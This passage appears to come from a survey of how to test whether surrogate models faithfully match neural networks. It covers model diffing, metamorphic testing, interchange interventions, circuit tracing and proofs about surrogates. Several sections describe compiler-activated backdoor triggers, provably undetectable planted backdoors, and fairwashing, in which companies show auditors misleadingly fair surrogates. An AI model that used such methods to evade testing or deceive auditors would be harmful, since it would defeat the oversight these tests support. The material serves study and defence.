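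Other methods use a language model to compare the answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) collects two models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real conversations. A language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and the method groups similar differences into statements of the form "Model A does X more". These statements need checking because the language model may report patterns that aren't there. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) divides the prompts into two sets, shows a language model about 20 pairs of answers from one set, and statistically tests the difference it suggests. The test is set so that, on average, at most about 5% of the reported differences should be false.

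Both methods depend on which prompts are used. If two models differ only when someone asks about a particular chemical, 1,000 ordinary conversations will probably not reveal the difference, however carefully the reader compares the answers.

### Inputs that nobody thought to vary

Sometimes all the test inputs share a property that nobody thought to vary. Friedman and colleagues give the example of early studies of the retina, which used simple bars and grids and so could not have revealed that some retinal cells respond only to an object moving differently from its background.

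In a recent example from power grids, the learned model is itself the surrogate, replacing a slow numerical solver. The solver calculates how much power each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without breaking physical limits. Developers test the learned model on new situations, but they store each one with the grid's connection points (called buses) numbered in only one order. The model should give the same answer when the buses are renumbered, because the grid itself hasn't changed.

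Peng and Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, checked this with metamorphic tests. These tests change an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output itself. They used 13 changes, such as renumbering buses, reordering table rows and splitting one generator into two equivalent halves. After each change, they converted the model's answer back to the original description and compared it with the model's earlier answer.

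None of the 17 systems examined passed more than seven of the 13 tests. Only two were trained models. The other 15 had random parameters and showed whether a design guarantees consistent answers before any training. With a tolerance a thousand times looser, every system still failed at least four tests.

A companion study shows how large the differences can be. Nair, Peng and Ravindran (2026), in *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates*, renumbered a standard grid of 14 buses. This changed one of the outputs of a trained model called GridSFM-Open by 30 megavolt-amperes, a unit of electrical power, and reordering the rows of a table changed it by twice as much. The model's stated range starts at 500 buses, so a grid of 14 is an unfair test on its own, but both changes also caused failures within that range. (Both studies are by researchers at the consulting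 firm Boston Consulting Group.)

Peng and Nair traced several of GridSFM-Open's failures to the code that prepares its inputs, which had an indexing bug and chose some reference points partly by their position in the list. More tests of the usual kind would not have revealed these problems, because they all used the same numbering. In the reweighting bound, r is therefore infinite for a renumbered grid.

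A failed metamorphic test doesn't show which answer is wrong, or even that either is, because a grid can have several equally good solutions. Nair and colleagues work out what does follow. If any two correct answers differ by at most D and the model's two answers differ by δ, then at least one of the model's answers is off by at least

(δ − D)/2.

If both errors were smaller than this, the two answers would be less than δ apart. When there is only one correct answer, D is zero, so at least one error is δ/2 or more.

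The same idea can expose an unfaithful surrogate of a neural network. Huang and colleagues' three-line program depends only on how often each character occurs, so shuffling a string can't change the program's answer. If shuffling changes the network's answer, the program and the network must disagree on at least one of the two strings. The tester can detect this without running the program or knowing which character is most frequent.

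### Differences that someone planted

A dishonest supplier could also deliberately create a model that matches its surrogate on every input a tester is likely to try, but differs on inputs that contain a trigger, a pattern known only to the supplier. If the trigger sets ten colour values in an image to exact levels, out of 256 possible levels each, a random image would contain it about once in 10²⁴ tries.

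Chen and colleagues showed that such differences can appear when a compiler translates a model, even if the compiler is official and unmodified. They prepared image classifiers in which a trigger had almost no effect before compilation. After compilation, the classifiers gave between 96.6% and 100% of images with the trigger a label the team had chosen in advance. Four tools for detecting hidden triggers scored the uncompiled models about the same as ordinary ones.

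On images without a trigger, the labels before and after compilation matched in 99.91% to 100% of cases. The range for ordinary classifiers was 99.94% to 100%, so a tester would not have suspected a trigger from the agreement rate. The team could also make a trigger work with only one combination of compiler and chip. A tester who compared the models on a different chip would have found no discrepancy, even when using the trigger.

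Such differences can exist without anyone planting them. Chen and colleagues compiled 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and searched for images on which the top two labels nearly tied. For 31 of the models, they found a pattern that made the original and compiled versions disagree at least 80% of the time, whatever filled the rest of the image. These patterns were large, so they are unlikely to turn up by accident, but they show that decision equivalence failed for 31 widely used models that nobody had prepared for an attack.

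*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted differences can't be found by any efficient method that only queries the models, whether it tests at random or searches cleverly. Such differences may not be common, since someone has to plant them, but a tester who doesn't trust the supplier can't rule them out with queries alone.

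### What a tester can do

The simplest response is to restrict the surrogate to the kinds of input it was tested on. A surrogate tested on strings of up to 150 characters can reject longer ones, and a hospital can test its surrogate on X-rays and accept nothing else. This also leaves fewer inputs for a proof of agreement to cover. *SimCert* (2026), for instance, certifies that a compressed network behaves similarly to its original over a bounded set of inputs.

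Converting every input to a standard form has a similar effect. If the software always sorts a grid's rows the same way before passing them to the model, the model never receives them in an unfamiliar order. Nair and colleagues removed the discrepancies on the 14-bus grid by sorting the rows and repairing the code, without retraining the model. But they could not show that any of their repairs preserved answer quality on every grid they studied. Restricting the domain also does little against triggers, because an image that contains one may look ordinary.

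A tester can also control how the models are made. A company that trains its own network and builds its own surrogate has much less reason to worry about planted differences than one that downloads a model from a stranger. Retraining a downloaded model may help but is not a complete defence. When Chen and colleagues retrained three of their prepared models, the trigger's success rate after compilation fell from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, compared with 10%, 10% and 1% for ordinary models. After retraining, the two versions still labelled some other inputs differently.

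Careful training can also reduce accidental differences. When Peng and Nair included renumbered and otherwise altered grids in the training data, typical inconsistency fell in all four models they tried. However, results worsened on some individual tests, and typical inconsistency was still hundreds of times their threshold.

Finally, a tester with access to the internal values of both models can compare those too. Two copies of a language model can pick the same word even when their internal values differ, so matching words provide little evidence about small differences between the copies. *DiFR* compares compressed versions of the internal values. In tests on two models with about 8 billion parameters each, it needed as few as one to four tokens to detect that someone had stored the parameters with only 4 bits each. The method suits copies that have the same layers as the original, but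 not a surrogate such as a three-line program, which has no such layers to compare.

A network's internal values on familiar inputs may also help predict what it will do on unfamiliar ones. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) tested this on five tasks. Features that influenced a model's answers on familiar inputs were better than other features at predicting whether its answers on unfamiliar inputs would be correct.

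In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), researchers trained 270 models to classify strings with one type of bracket. The models fell into groups that followed different rules on new kinds of string, and patterns in their internal values on familiar strings helped to predict which rule each would follow. This is more encouraging than Friedman and colleagues' results, but these patterns predicted the rule even in models whose calculations did not depend on them.

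## Does matching output show that the surrogate works the way the original does?

Selection sort finds the smallest number in a list, swaps it into first place and repeats this with the rest of the list. Merge sort puts neighbouring numbers into sorted pairs, merges the pairs into sorted groups of four, and so on. Both turn 4, 3, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 3, 4, and their outputs match on every other list of numbers too. Input-output tests therefore cannot show which of the two methods a program uses, and neither can a proof that the outputs always match.

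Selection sort and merge sort return the same sorted list, but stopping them early shows that they work differently. After one pass through 4, 3, 2, 1, selection sort has produced 1, 3, 2, 4 and merge sort has produced 3, 4, 1, 2. An engineer who wants to remove part of a network, retrain it or find the cause of a wrong answer therefore needs a surrogate that works the way the network does. A surrogate that works differently can still be used to predict the network's outputs if there is good evidence that the two agree on the relevant inputs.

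A tester can extend differential testing to mechanisms. This involves making the same change, called an intervention, in the original and the surrogate, then comparing the effects.

### Deleting part of the input

The simplest intervention needs no access to a model's internals. *Surrogate Fidelity* uses it to check whether an open language model, whose internals anyone can inspect, can stand in for one available only through an API. These surrogates were not built to copy the originals.

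The researchers gave eleven models short passages with yes-or-no questions and measured how strongly each model favoured one answer over the other. They then deleted one sentence at a time and measured how much this preference changed. For the typical pair of models, r² (the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's explains) was 0.72 for the preferences but only 0.45 for the effects of the deletions. Across seven sets of tests, the two models agreed more closely on predictions than on the effects of deletions in 360 of 385 comparisons of model pairs.

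Random variation doesn't explain this, because repeated measurements agreed with an r² of at least 0.91. But the count of 360 exaggerates the contrast. If two models score every "yes" question near +5 and every "no" question near −5, with small unrelated variations, their r² is close to 1 over all the questions but near zero among the "yes" questions alone. Similarly, among questions here whose correct answer was "yes", the typical r² was 0.50 for predictions and 0.43 for deletions, and among "no" questions it was 0.41 and 0.43. When both models were right, they agreed more about the deletions than about the predictions.

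Looking inside the models without intervening was even less informative. Attention in the open models fell on much the same parts of the text, with a typical r² of 0.90, but one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in how another responded to deletions.

A surrogate of this kind can still be useful for some questions. In the third of questions where one sentence strongly supported the answer of Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, Qwen identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o's answer 82% of the time. In the rest, it did so 47% of the time.

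### Swapping internal values

Deletions show which parts of the input matter, but not what the model calculates from them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out a theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful account of a network's calculation. Their main tool is the interchange intervention, which has three steps:

1. Run the model on one input, the source, and record an internal value.
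2. Run it on another input, the base, but replace that internal value with the recorded one.
3. Let the rest of the calculation finish and note the output.

The tester does this in both models. Following *PLOT* (2026), we can write the comparison as

M(b; h ← h(c)) = S(b; Z ← Z(c)),

where M is the original, S the surrogate, b the base and c the source. Z is a variable in the surrogate, and h is the place in the network that supposedly holds the same information.

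Suppose a surrogate and a network give the same sum for any three numbers. The surrogate computes x + y and then adds z, and someone claims that a particular unit in the network also holds x + y. To test this, we run each model on a base input of 1, 2, 3, but replace its intermediate value with the one it computes for a source input of 4, 5, 9. In the surrogate, x + y is 9 for the source, so the swap changes the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. If the claim is right, swapping the unit's value in the network also gives 12. But if the unit holds y + z, its value for the source is 14, and the network outputs 1 + 14 = 15, revealing a difference that comparing the models' sums can't detect.

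A badly chosen swap would not have revealed this difference. With 4, 5, 6 as the source, swapping a unit that holds x + y gives 9 + 3 = 12, and swapping a unit that holds y + z gives 1 + 11 = 12. The results are the same whenever x and z change by the same amount, so a tester needs many varied pairs of inputs.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) measures interchange intervention accuracy, the share of matched swaps that give the same output in both models. The 3/n bound also applies when n independent random swaps produce no mismatch, but the domain is much larger because it consists of pairs of inputs. The small transformers of Gross and colleagues, which find the largest of four numbers, have about 17 million possible inputs but nearly 300 trillion pairs.

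The tester also has to find where the network holds the value, which may be spread over several units. Suppose one unit holds (x + y) + z and another holds (x + y) − z. When x, y and z are 1, 2 and 3, the units hold 6 and 0. To change x + y from 3 to 9 without changing z, the tester has to raise both units by 6. Geiger and colleagues extend the theory to cover values spread over overlapping sets of units. Searching many locations carries the same risk as choosing among many surrogates, because one may match by luck. It is safer to search with one set of pairs and confirm the result with another.

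Ordinary fidelity scores are a special case of this theory, in which the surrogate has an input and an output but nothing in between.

Geiger and colleagues also fit causal scrubbing into the theory. This method uses swaps that should leave the output unchanged. Suppose the claim is that a unit's value depends only on x + y. The tester can replace the unit's value on the input (1, 2, 3) with its value on (0, 3, 8), because x + y is 3 in both cases, and the network should still output 6. If the unit instead holds y + z, the new value is 11 and the output becomes 12, which refutes the claim.

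Passing such a test can be very weak evidence. If the network ignores the unit, no replacement changes the output and the claim passes. A claim also passes if it is too vague. For example, if it says only that the unit's value depends on the whole input (x, y and z), the tester can swap values only between identical inputs, which changes nothing. Swaps that should change the output reveal when the network ignores the unit, so it makes sense to use them alongside swaps that should leave the output unchanged.

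### What to put in place of a missing part

The usual test of a circuit is to switch off, or ablate, the rest of the network and check whether the behaviour persists. The result depends on what replaces the parts that are switched off. Suppose a network outputs "yes" when A + B is at least 12, where A is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 5 and B is independently 9, 10 or 11. To test the claim that A alone is the circuit, the tester has to choose what value to put in place of B.

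| Replacement for B | How often the circuit matches the network |
|---|---|
| Its average, 10 | 89% |
| Its value on another random input | 85% |
| Zero | 33% |

If zero replaces B, the total never reaches 12 and the circuit always outputs "no". Each of these scores describes a different intervention and none is the true one, so a circuit's faithfulness score means little without the replacement rule. This affects real circuits too, since many of those found with zeros or averages failed when Hadad and colleagues allowed other replacement values.

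Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, distrust deletion for two reasons. Setting a value to zero may fail to remove the intended information or may disturb other information. It can also put the network in a state that no real input produces, where its behaviour may have little to do with how it normally works.

Some explanations of image classifiers list concepts, such as "wheel" and "handlebar", and give each an importance. SURF evaluates such an explanation without deletion, by turning it into a surrogate. For each possible label, it multiplies the strength of each concept by its importance, adds up the results and compares the total with the network's score for that label.

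They also tested the measure itself by spoiling an explanation on purpose and checking whether its score got worse. They started with a perfect explanation, taken from the weights of the network's last layer, and replaced the importances with random numbers. An earlier measure still gave the spoiled explanation a perfect score because it never used the importances. SURF detected the damage, but only when it compared more than the top label. The surrogate still chose the network's label for 97.5% of images, while the correlation between the two models' rankings of all the labels fell from 1 to 0.13.

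The same thing happened with real explanations. Kumar and Ahuja compared seven methods on object photographs, and four matched the network's label at least 98% of the time. But even the best of the seven assigned about a fifth of the probability to different labels than the network did. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. The result is fairly damning because SURF examines only the last layer, where the network's calculation is a weighted sum and should be easiest to explain.

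### A network that bypassed its program

Installing a surrogate in the network doesn't necessarily settle whether the surrogate works the way the original does, because a model can contain a program without using it. Somani took this approach when he replaced attention heads with short symbolic programs before verifying the resulting circuit.

In a model with about 8,000 parameters, he installed programs for choosing closing quotation marks and brackets, then retrained the whole model to repair the damage. The model behaved correctly again, but its calculation bypassed the programs. He changed the training so that removing a program would hurt performance. Each replaced head then became important, but part of the work moved to a later head. He succeeded after replacing that head too and training against this kind of bypass in both the full model and the circuit.

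The same approach failed in the model about the size of GPT-2 small. Retraining restored the right answer on every prompt, but Somani could then remove both programs without changing any of the model's choices. Comparing outputs with the programs in place would not have shown that the model's choices didn't depend on them.

He then checked whether retraining had created the bypass. Before he installed any program, the model still answered 1,256 of 1,280 prompts correctly with the two heads switched off. It therefore already had a backup route for 98% of the prompts, and retraining only had to extend it to the other 24.

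This is why he froze everything outside the programs for the final model. The parameters he still trained have no effect when the programs are switched off, so any improvement has to come through the programs. With the programs removed after training, the model is exactly what it would have been without the training, and it again gets 1,256 answers right. This rules out a new bypass by construction. The old bypass remains, so the model has both a verified circuit for quotation marks and a second route that can do nearly all of the same work.

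### Anthropic's replacement models

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build surrogates for much larger language models at the AI company Anthropic. They keep the attention heads but replace the other main components, called MLPs, with transcoders, which are networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output using only a few active units at a time. These units, called features, often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as "the capital of a country".

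This replacement model, when run in full, is a rather poor copy of the original. For an 18-layer model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The team chose prompts that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match on ordinary text may well be better.

A local replacement model, built to study a single prompt, adds back whatever the transcoders got wrong on that prompt and freezes the attention patterns at their original values. These corrections guarantee that its output matches the original's exactly, so the match is no evidence about the mechanism. Similarly, x² and 3x both equal 9 at x = 3, but at x = 4 they equal 16 and 12.

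So the team changed internal values in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. The team treats the circuits it finds in these surrogates as hypotheses and tests them by intervening on the original, which seems right given these discrepancies.

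Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows that a transcoder can match the original's output while computing it differently. The original takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, handling each number separately. Olah trained a transcoder to copy it and repeated the input 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, … in the training data. The transcoder learned a feature, absent from the original, that activates only for this input and produces the whole answer. Training favours having few features active, so the transcoder used this one feature instead of three general ones.

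The two models respond differently to a small change in the input. If the first number drops from 1 to 0.9, only the first output of the original changes. The surrogate's special feature produces all three outputs together, so they all change. A model's Jacobian is a table of how sensitive each output is to each input. When Olah added a penalty for differences between the two models' Jacobians, the special feature disappeared, although some of the other features were still slightly off. He describes the work as very preliminary, and he doesn't expect perfectly matching Jacobians to be desirable in real models, where many features share the same units.

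Olah notes that replacing a model one layer at a time limits how far the surrogate's mechanism can diverge from the original's, much as two sorting programs that must match after every step are probably the same program. The transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* are less constrained, because a feature in one layer can write directly to all later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that training therefore favors transcoders that skip steps in the original computation.

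In the main example, described in a LessWrong post about the same project, the researchers built a two-layer network that outputs "true" if exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. Its first layer makes the two comparisons and its second layer combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers on all 16 possible inputs, yet none of its second-layer features was ever active. It had learned a lookup table that goes straight from the inputs to the answer. Cutting the connection between the two layers breaks the original network, but the transcoder has no such connection.

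So neither testing every input nor comparing the layers' outputs revealed the difference. The training favoured the shortcut because active features are penalised, but letting an active feature write to another layer adds little penalty.

The evidence that a surrogate can match a real language model's output while working differently is indirect. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits built with cross-layer transcoders attributed nearly all of the answer to features in the first two layers, while circuits built with single-layer transcoders spread the attribution fairly evenly across layers. At least one of these sets of circuits must be misleading, but nobody knows the model's true circuits.

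### When several explanations pass

Even good interventions may leave more than one candidate circuit. Suppose a network that adds three non-negative numbers, x, y and z, computes x + y in two places and then adds z to the larger copy. One researcher finds a circuit that includes only the first copy, another finds one that includes only the second, and each sets the missing copy to zero. Both circuits give the right answer on every input, so no test of this kind can establish which is "the" circuit.

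Swaps sometimes reveal a problem. With 1, 2, 3 as the base and 4, 5, 9 as the source, swapping only the first copy gives copies of 9 and 3. The network uses the 9 and outputs 12, as predicted by the claim that the first copy holds x + y. With base and source reversed, the copies are 3 and 9. The network still uses the 9 and outputs 18, but the claim predicts 3 + 9 = 12. Only swapping both copies together gives the right result in both directions.

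Testing every swap would still leave some ambiguity. A program that stores 100 − (x + y) and later undoes the subtraction responds to every swap exactly as a program that stores x + y does. Few people would mind, because anything they could do with one description would also work with the other.

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, know of no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real transformers, so they evaluate their methods on artificial networks whose circuits are known by construction. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes how to train a network so that its responses to swaps of internal values match those of a chosen program, and Tan and colleagues use a stricter version. Only 8 of the 30 networks they tried to add passed their checks, so it is hard to obtain a network with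 a known mechanism even when someone designs that mechanism.

One reply is to make a narrower claim. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) defines abstraction between models relative to a chosen set of queries. For neural networks, it suggests that the set could include only interventions that use values the network actually produces. One could then claim, for example, that the surrogate correctly predicts the effect of swapping one particular value between any two inputs with numbers from 0 to 100. Several surrogates can satisfy this claim, and they are equally good for anyone who needs only those predictions. A tester can test the claim on random swaps from the stated set. However, the claim doesn't cover changes outside the set, such as retraining the network.

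Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation that passes the tests. This is a sensible tie-breaker, but it can favor the wrong explanation if the tests are weak. Olah's special feature and the Boolean lookup table were both simpler than the true mechanism by the measure used in their training. Readable circuits may also be unfaithful. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports evidence of this for circuits from transformers whose parameters are mostly zero, a design meant to make them easier to interpret. Olah considers simplicity a less serious concern than faithfulness, because an unfaithful explanation misleads, while a true but complicated one takes effort to understand.

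How much of this matters depends on what the surrogate is for. In the comments on the LessWrong post, one reader cared about unfaithful circuits only if they led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested running the Boolean transcoder on values other than the two it was trained on. One of the researchers replied that two models could multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and still have different circuits. A wider range of test inputs would be enough for that reader's purpose, but someone who plans to remove or repair part of a multiplier has to intervene to find out which method it uses.

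## What does a proof about the surrogate say about the original?

A proof about a surrogate's outputs also holds for the original model wherever the two give the same outputs, even if they work differently. Suppose a network decides who may open a file, and an engineer proves that its surrogate, a decision tree, never lets a stranger open it. The network can then let a stranger open the file only in cases where it disagrees with the tree.

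### Adding the disagreement probability

If the network breaks the rule on some input, then either the tree breaks it there too or the two disagree there. For any test distribution, therefore,

Pr[original violates the rule] ≤ Pr[surrogate violates the rule] + p.

The proof makes the first term on the right zero. By the 3/n bound, 3,000 random tests without a disagreement put p below about 0.1%, so the network breaks the rule on at most about 0.1% of inputs from that distribution. At that rate, 10 million uses could still produce up to about 10,000 violations.

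The comparator has to be at least as strict as the rule. Tests that compare only labels can't support a claim that the network is never more than 99% confident.

If it is easy to see whether an answer breaks the rule, a tester can get the same bound without a surrogate, because 3,000 answers from the network without a violation also put its violation rate below 0.1%. The surrogate helps when a single answer is hard to judge, such as a chess move that might allow a forced loss twenty moves later. It also helps when someone thinks of a new rule after the tests, because the old bound on p covers any rule they can prove for the surrogate.

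Violations rarer than p can be missing from the surrogate. Suppose the network wrongly lets a stranger in on one request in 100,000, and the tree copies it perfectly everywhere else. The proof about the tree is valid, and 3,000 tests will probably show no disagreement, but the network will make about 100 of these mistakes in 10 million uses. Simplification tends to produce such surrogates, because a builder who minimises unfaithfulness plus λ times complexity will drop a branch that matters for only one input in 100,000, unless λ is tiny.

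### Fairwashing

Someone can also choose a surrogate because it leaves out the original's violations. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) imagine a company whose model treats two groups unequally. When people complain, the company shows them a simple surrogate that matches most of the model's decisions but is much fairer.

To show that this is possible, the team wrote LaundryML, a program that searches for lists of if-then rules with a low value of

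(1 − β) × (disagreement with the original) + β × (unfairness) + λ × (number of rules).

Unfairness here is the gap between the shares of the two groups that receive a given prediction, and β sets its weight in the search. From the results, the team picked the most faithful rule list that was at most half as unfair as the original, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote).

| Prediction task | Groups compared | Surrogate's fidelity | Original's unfairness | Surrogate's unfairness |
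|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Women and men | 90.8% | 0.13 | 0.058 |
| Reoffending within two years | Black and white defendants | 74.8% | 0.17 | 0.080 |

The second surrogate disagrees with its original on a quarter of people, so a careful reader might reject it. The first is more worrying because an auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature in the original income model but the least important in the surrogate.

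The transfer rule above doesn't cover this case directly, because unfairness is a property of many outputs together. A similar rule does. If the models disagree on a share p₁ of one group and p₂ of the other, each group's rate of favourable predictions can shift by at most that much, so

unfairness of the original ≤ unfairness of the surrogate + p₁ + p₂.

For the income model, if the disagreement rate were 9.2% in both groups, the original's unfairness could be as high as 0.058 + 0.184 = 0.242. The original could therefore be about four times as unfair as its surrogate, even with a fidelity of 90.8%. If one group is small, its disagreement rate can be much higher than the overall rate.

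Later experiments made fairwashing look easier. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) reports tests on four datasets with several kinds of original model, including neural networks. The surrogates were less than half as unfair as the originals, with fidelity above 92%, 96%, 81% and 90% on the four datasets. Surrogates built without regard to fairness were only slightly more faithful, so a fidelity score would not have revealed the manipulation.

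Fresh data would not have helped much either, because fidelity and unfairness were similar for people the search had not used. One surrogate matched the network it was built for on 95% of people, and it also matched three other models on 93% to 95%.

An auditor can instead check fidelity in each group separately. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes this approach, in which a large fidelity gap between groups suggests fairwashing. But any imperfect surrogate will have some gap, and the paper notes that no method eliminates fairwashing in general. An auditor who can run the original on enough people from both groups should measure the original's unfairness directly. Fairwashing is most dangerous when the company shows only the surrogate.

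Even access to the original may not be enough if the company can influence the inputs. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies companies that give a regulator a doctored sample of their data. On one dataset, statistical tests missed the manipulation when the sample was 10% of the data but detected it when the sample was 20%. A company can also build a model that discriminates on all realistic inputs but not on the artificial ones that common explanation methods generate. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats an attack of this kind and tests AXE, a method for scoring explanations. AXE always scored the explanation that named the protected feature, such as race, above the misleading ones.

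### When the outputs are always close

A proof that the two models stay close on every input in the domain removes the need for p. If their outputs never differ by more than ε and the surrogate meets a limit with at least ε to spare, the original meets the limit too. For example, if a surrogate of a heating controller provably never sets a temperature above 79.5 degrees, and the original is always within 0.3 degrees of it, the original never goes above 79.8. For a claim about which label scores highest, the surrogate's top score must lead every other score by more than 2ε.

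As with testing, the surrogate may be unnecessary, because a verifier that can handle both networks well enough to calculate ε can often check the limit on the original directly. Using a surrogate makes most sense for a series of similar models. An engineer could verify one version of a network thoroughly and then prove only that each rounded or slightly retrained copy stays close to it.

If the surrogate is exact, ε is zero and every proof about its outputs also holds for the original. Vidal and Ferry describe methods that find and remove ReLUs that are always on or always off, without changing any of the network's predictions. They also describe recent work on tree ensembles that guarantees matching predictions only in the region where realistic inputs lie, or only in the part of that region where the original is confident. If the surrogate follows the safety rule throughout such a region,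 the original can break the rule only outside it. The probability of a violation is then at most the chance that an input falls outside the region. A tester can estimate that chance without running either model if the region depends only on the input.

Another option is to use the surrogate to find a claim and then prove that claim about the original. In *Data-Driven Discovery and Rigorous Certification of Periodic Solutions in Infinite-Dimensional Dynamical Systems*, Loh and Mireles James (2026) do this for physical systems described by differential equations. They fit a small set of equations to data from a complicated system and look for a periodic orbit, a motion that repeats forever. They then prove, with computer assistance, that the complicated system has a true periodic orbit nearby.

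This worked for the Mackey–Glass equation, a model of physiological control, where the true orbit lies within 6 × 10⁻⁴ of the surrogate's prediction. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaos, the distance was at most 10⁻⁵, but that surrogate was trained on exact values calculated from the equation. Surrogates trained on simulated sensor readings needed corrections before the proof succeeded.

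Each certificate covers only one orbit. A proof can fail even if the surrogate is accurate, because the error estimates may be too loose. The approach also needs a mathematical description of the original that a proof can use. These equations provide one, and so does a small network. For example, Gross and colleagues used an explanation of their transformers to shorten proofs about the transformers themselves.

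### Long runs

Controllers and game players make many decisions in a row, and each decision affects what they face next. If the original and the surrogate start in the same state and meet the same chance events, they follow the same path until they first disagree. After that, they may end up in quite different situations.

Let eₜ be the probability that the two would choose differently in the state that the original reaches at step t. The chance of at least one disagreement in T steps is then at most

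e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T = T × (average disagreement rate per step).

If the surrogate provably never crashes, the original can crash only in a run where the two disagree. The original's chance of crashing in a run is therefore at most the average disagreement rate per step multiplied by the number of steps. With a rate of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this bound is 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. If disagreements occurred independently at each step at that rate, about 63% of runs would contain at least one.

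The average must come from states that the original (or the surrogate) reaches in its own runs, so a low disagreement rate on unrelated states isn't enough. Steps within a run are rarely independent, so it is safer to count whole runs. By the zero-disagreement bound, about 300 independent runs without a disagreement put the chance of a disagreement in the next run below 1%. For runs of 1,000 steps, that takes about 300,000 comparisons.

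How often a surrogate disagrees with the original can be a poor guide to how well it performs. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives a small example with two surrogates. One differs from the original in only one state but earns no reward, while the other differs in almost every state and earns nearly the maximum.

Bastani and colleagues therefore weight each state by how much reward a wrong choice there would lose, as estimated by the original. If a single mistake can forfeit all the remaining reward, an ordinary bound on the lost reward grows with T², since there are T chances to make a mistake and each can lose up to T. Their bound grows only with T if the surrogate is reliable in the states where a mistake would lose a lot of reward.

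### Deploying the surrogate

Bastani and colleagues use this weighting in VIPER, a method that extracts a decision tree from a trained network. VIPER runs the current tree, records what the network would have done in the states the tree reached, adds these examples to the data and trains a new tree. The extracted tree can replace the network, and a proof about the tree then applies directly to the system in use.

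They tested this on a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to keep a bouncing ball off the bottom of the screen. The network had a perfect average score over 50 games, and an extracted tree with 31 nodes also played perfectly. They then used an SMT solver to try to prove that, whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, the tree gets it moving upwards again within 40 steps. This would show that the tree never loses, however long the game lasts.

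The solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle swung back and forth and could miss it. The team added one question to the top of the tree so that it made a safer move in that case. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. All of these checks took less than five seconds.

The network didn't have this fault. A counterexample for a surrogate therefore shows only a possible fault in the original, and someone has to test it there. But Bastani and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network had other faults. The tree was worse than the network in one known case before the repair, and afterwards only the tree had a guarantee.

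VIPER's tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and earned about 4% less reward than the network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that people can't follow trees this deep, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER doesn't find the best trade-off between size and performance. The first objection matters less for proofs, because a solver can check a tree that no person could follow. The proof also needs an exact model of the game, which is a bigger limitation. The VIPER team had one for its simplified Pong but not for the original Atari game, where the team could prove only that small changes to some states would not change the tree's move. The tree also receives the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers, so the proof doesn't cover software that reads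 them from a picture.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues against using an opaque model at all for decisions that seriously affect people's lives. Nobody would need the original if a surrogate matched it perfectly. A surrogate that matches it only 90% of the time gives wrong explanations 10% of the time, and people can't tell which ones to trust. Rudin recommends training an interpretable model from the start.

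One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin points out that COMPAS may not use race at all, since age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern. A surrogate can therefore suggest a fault that the original doesn't have, as well as hide one that it does. Rudin also thinks COMPAS is unnecessary, because a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts arrests equally well.

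Rudin's argument depends on whether simple models are accurate enough. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and reports that she has never encountered a high-stakes problem that required an opaque model. Most of her evidence comes from data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. Vidal and Ferry agree that interpretable models are preferable where possible, but say that complex models often predict better and that single decision trees are rarely competitive on complex tasks.

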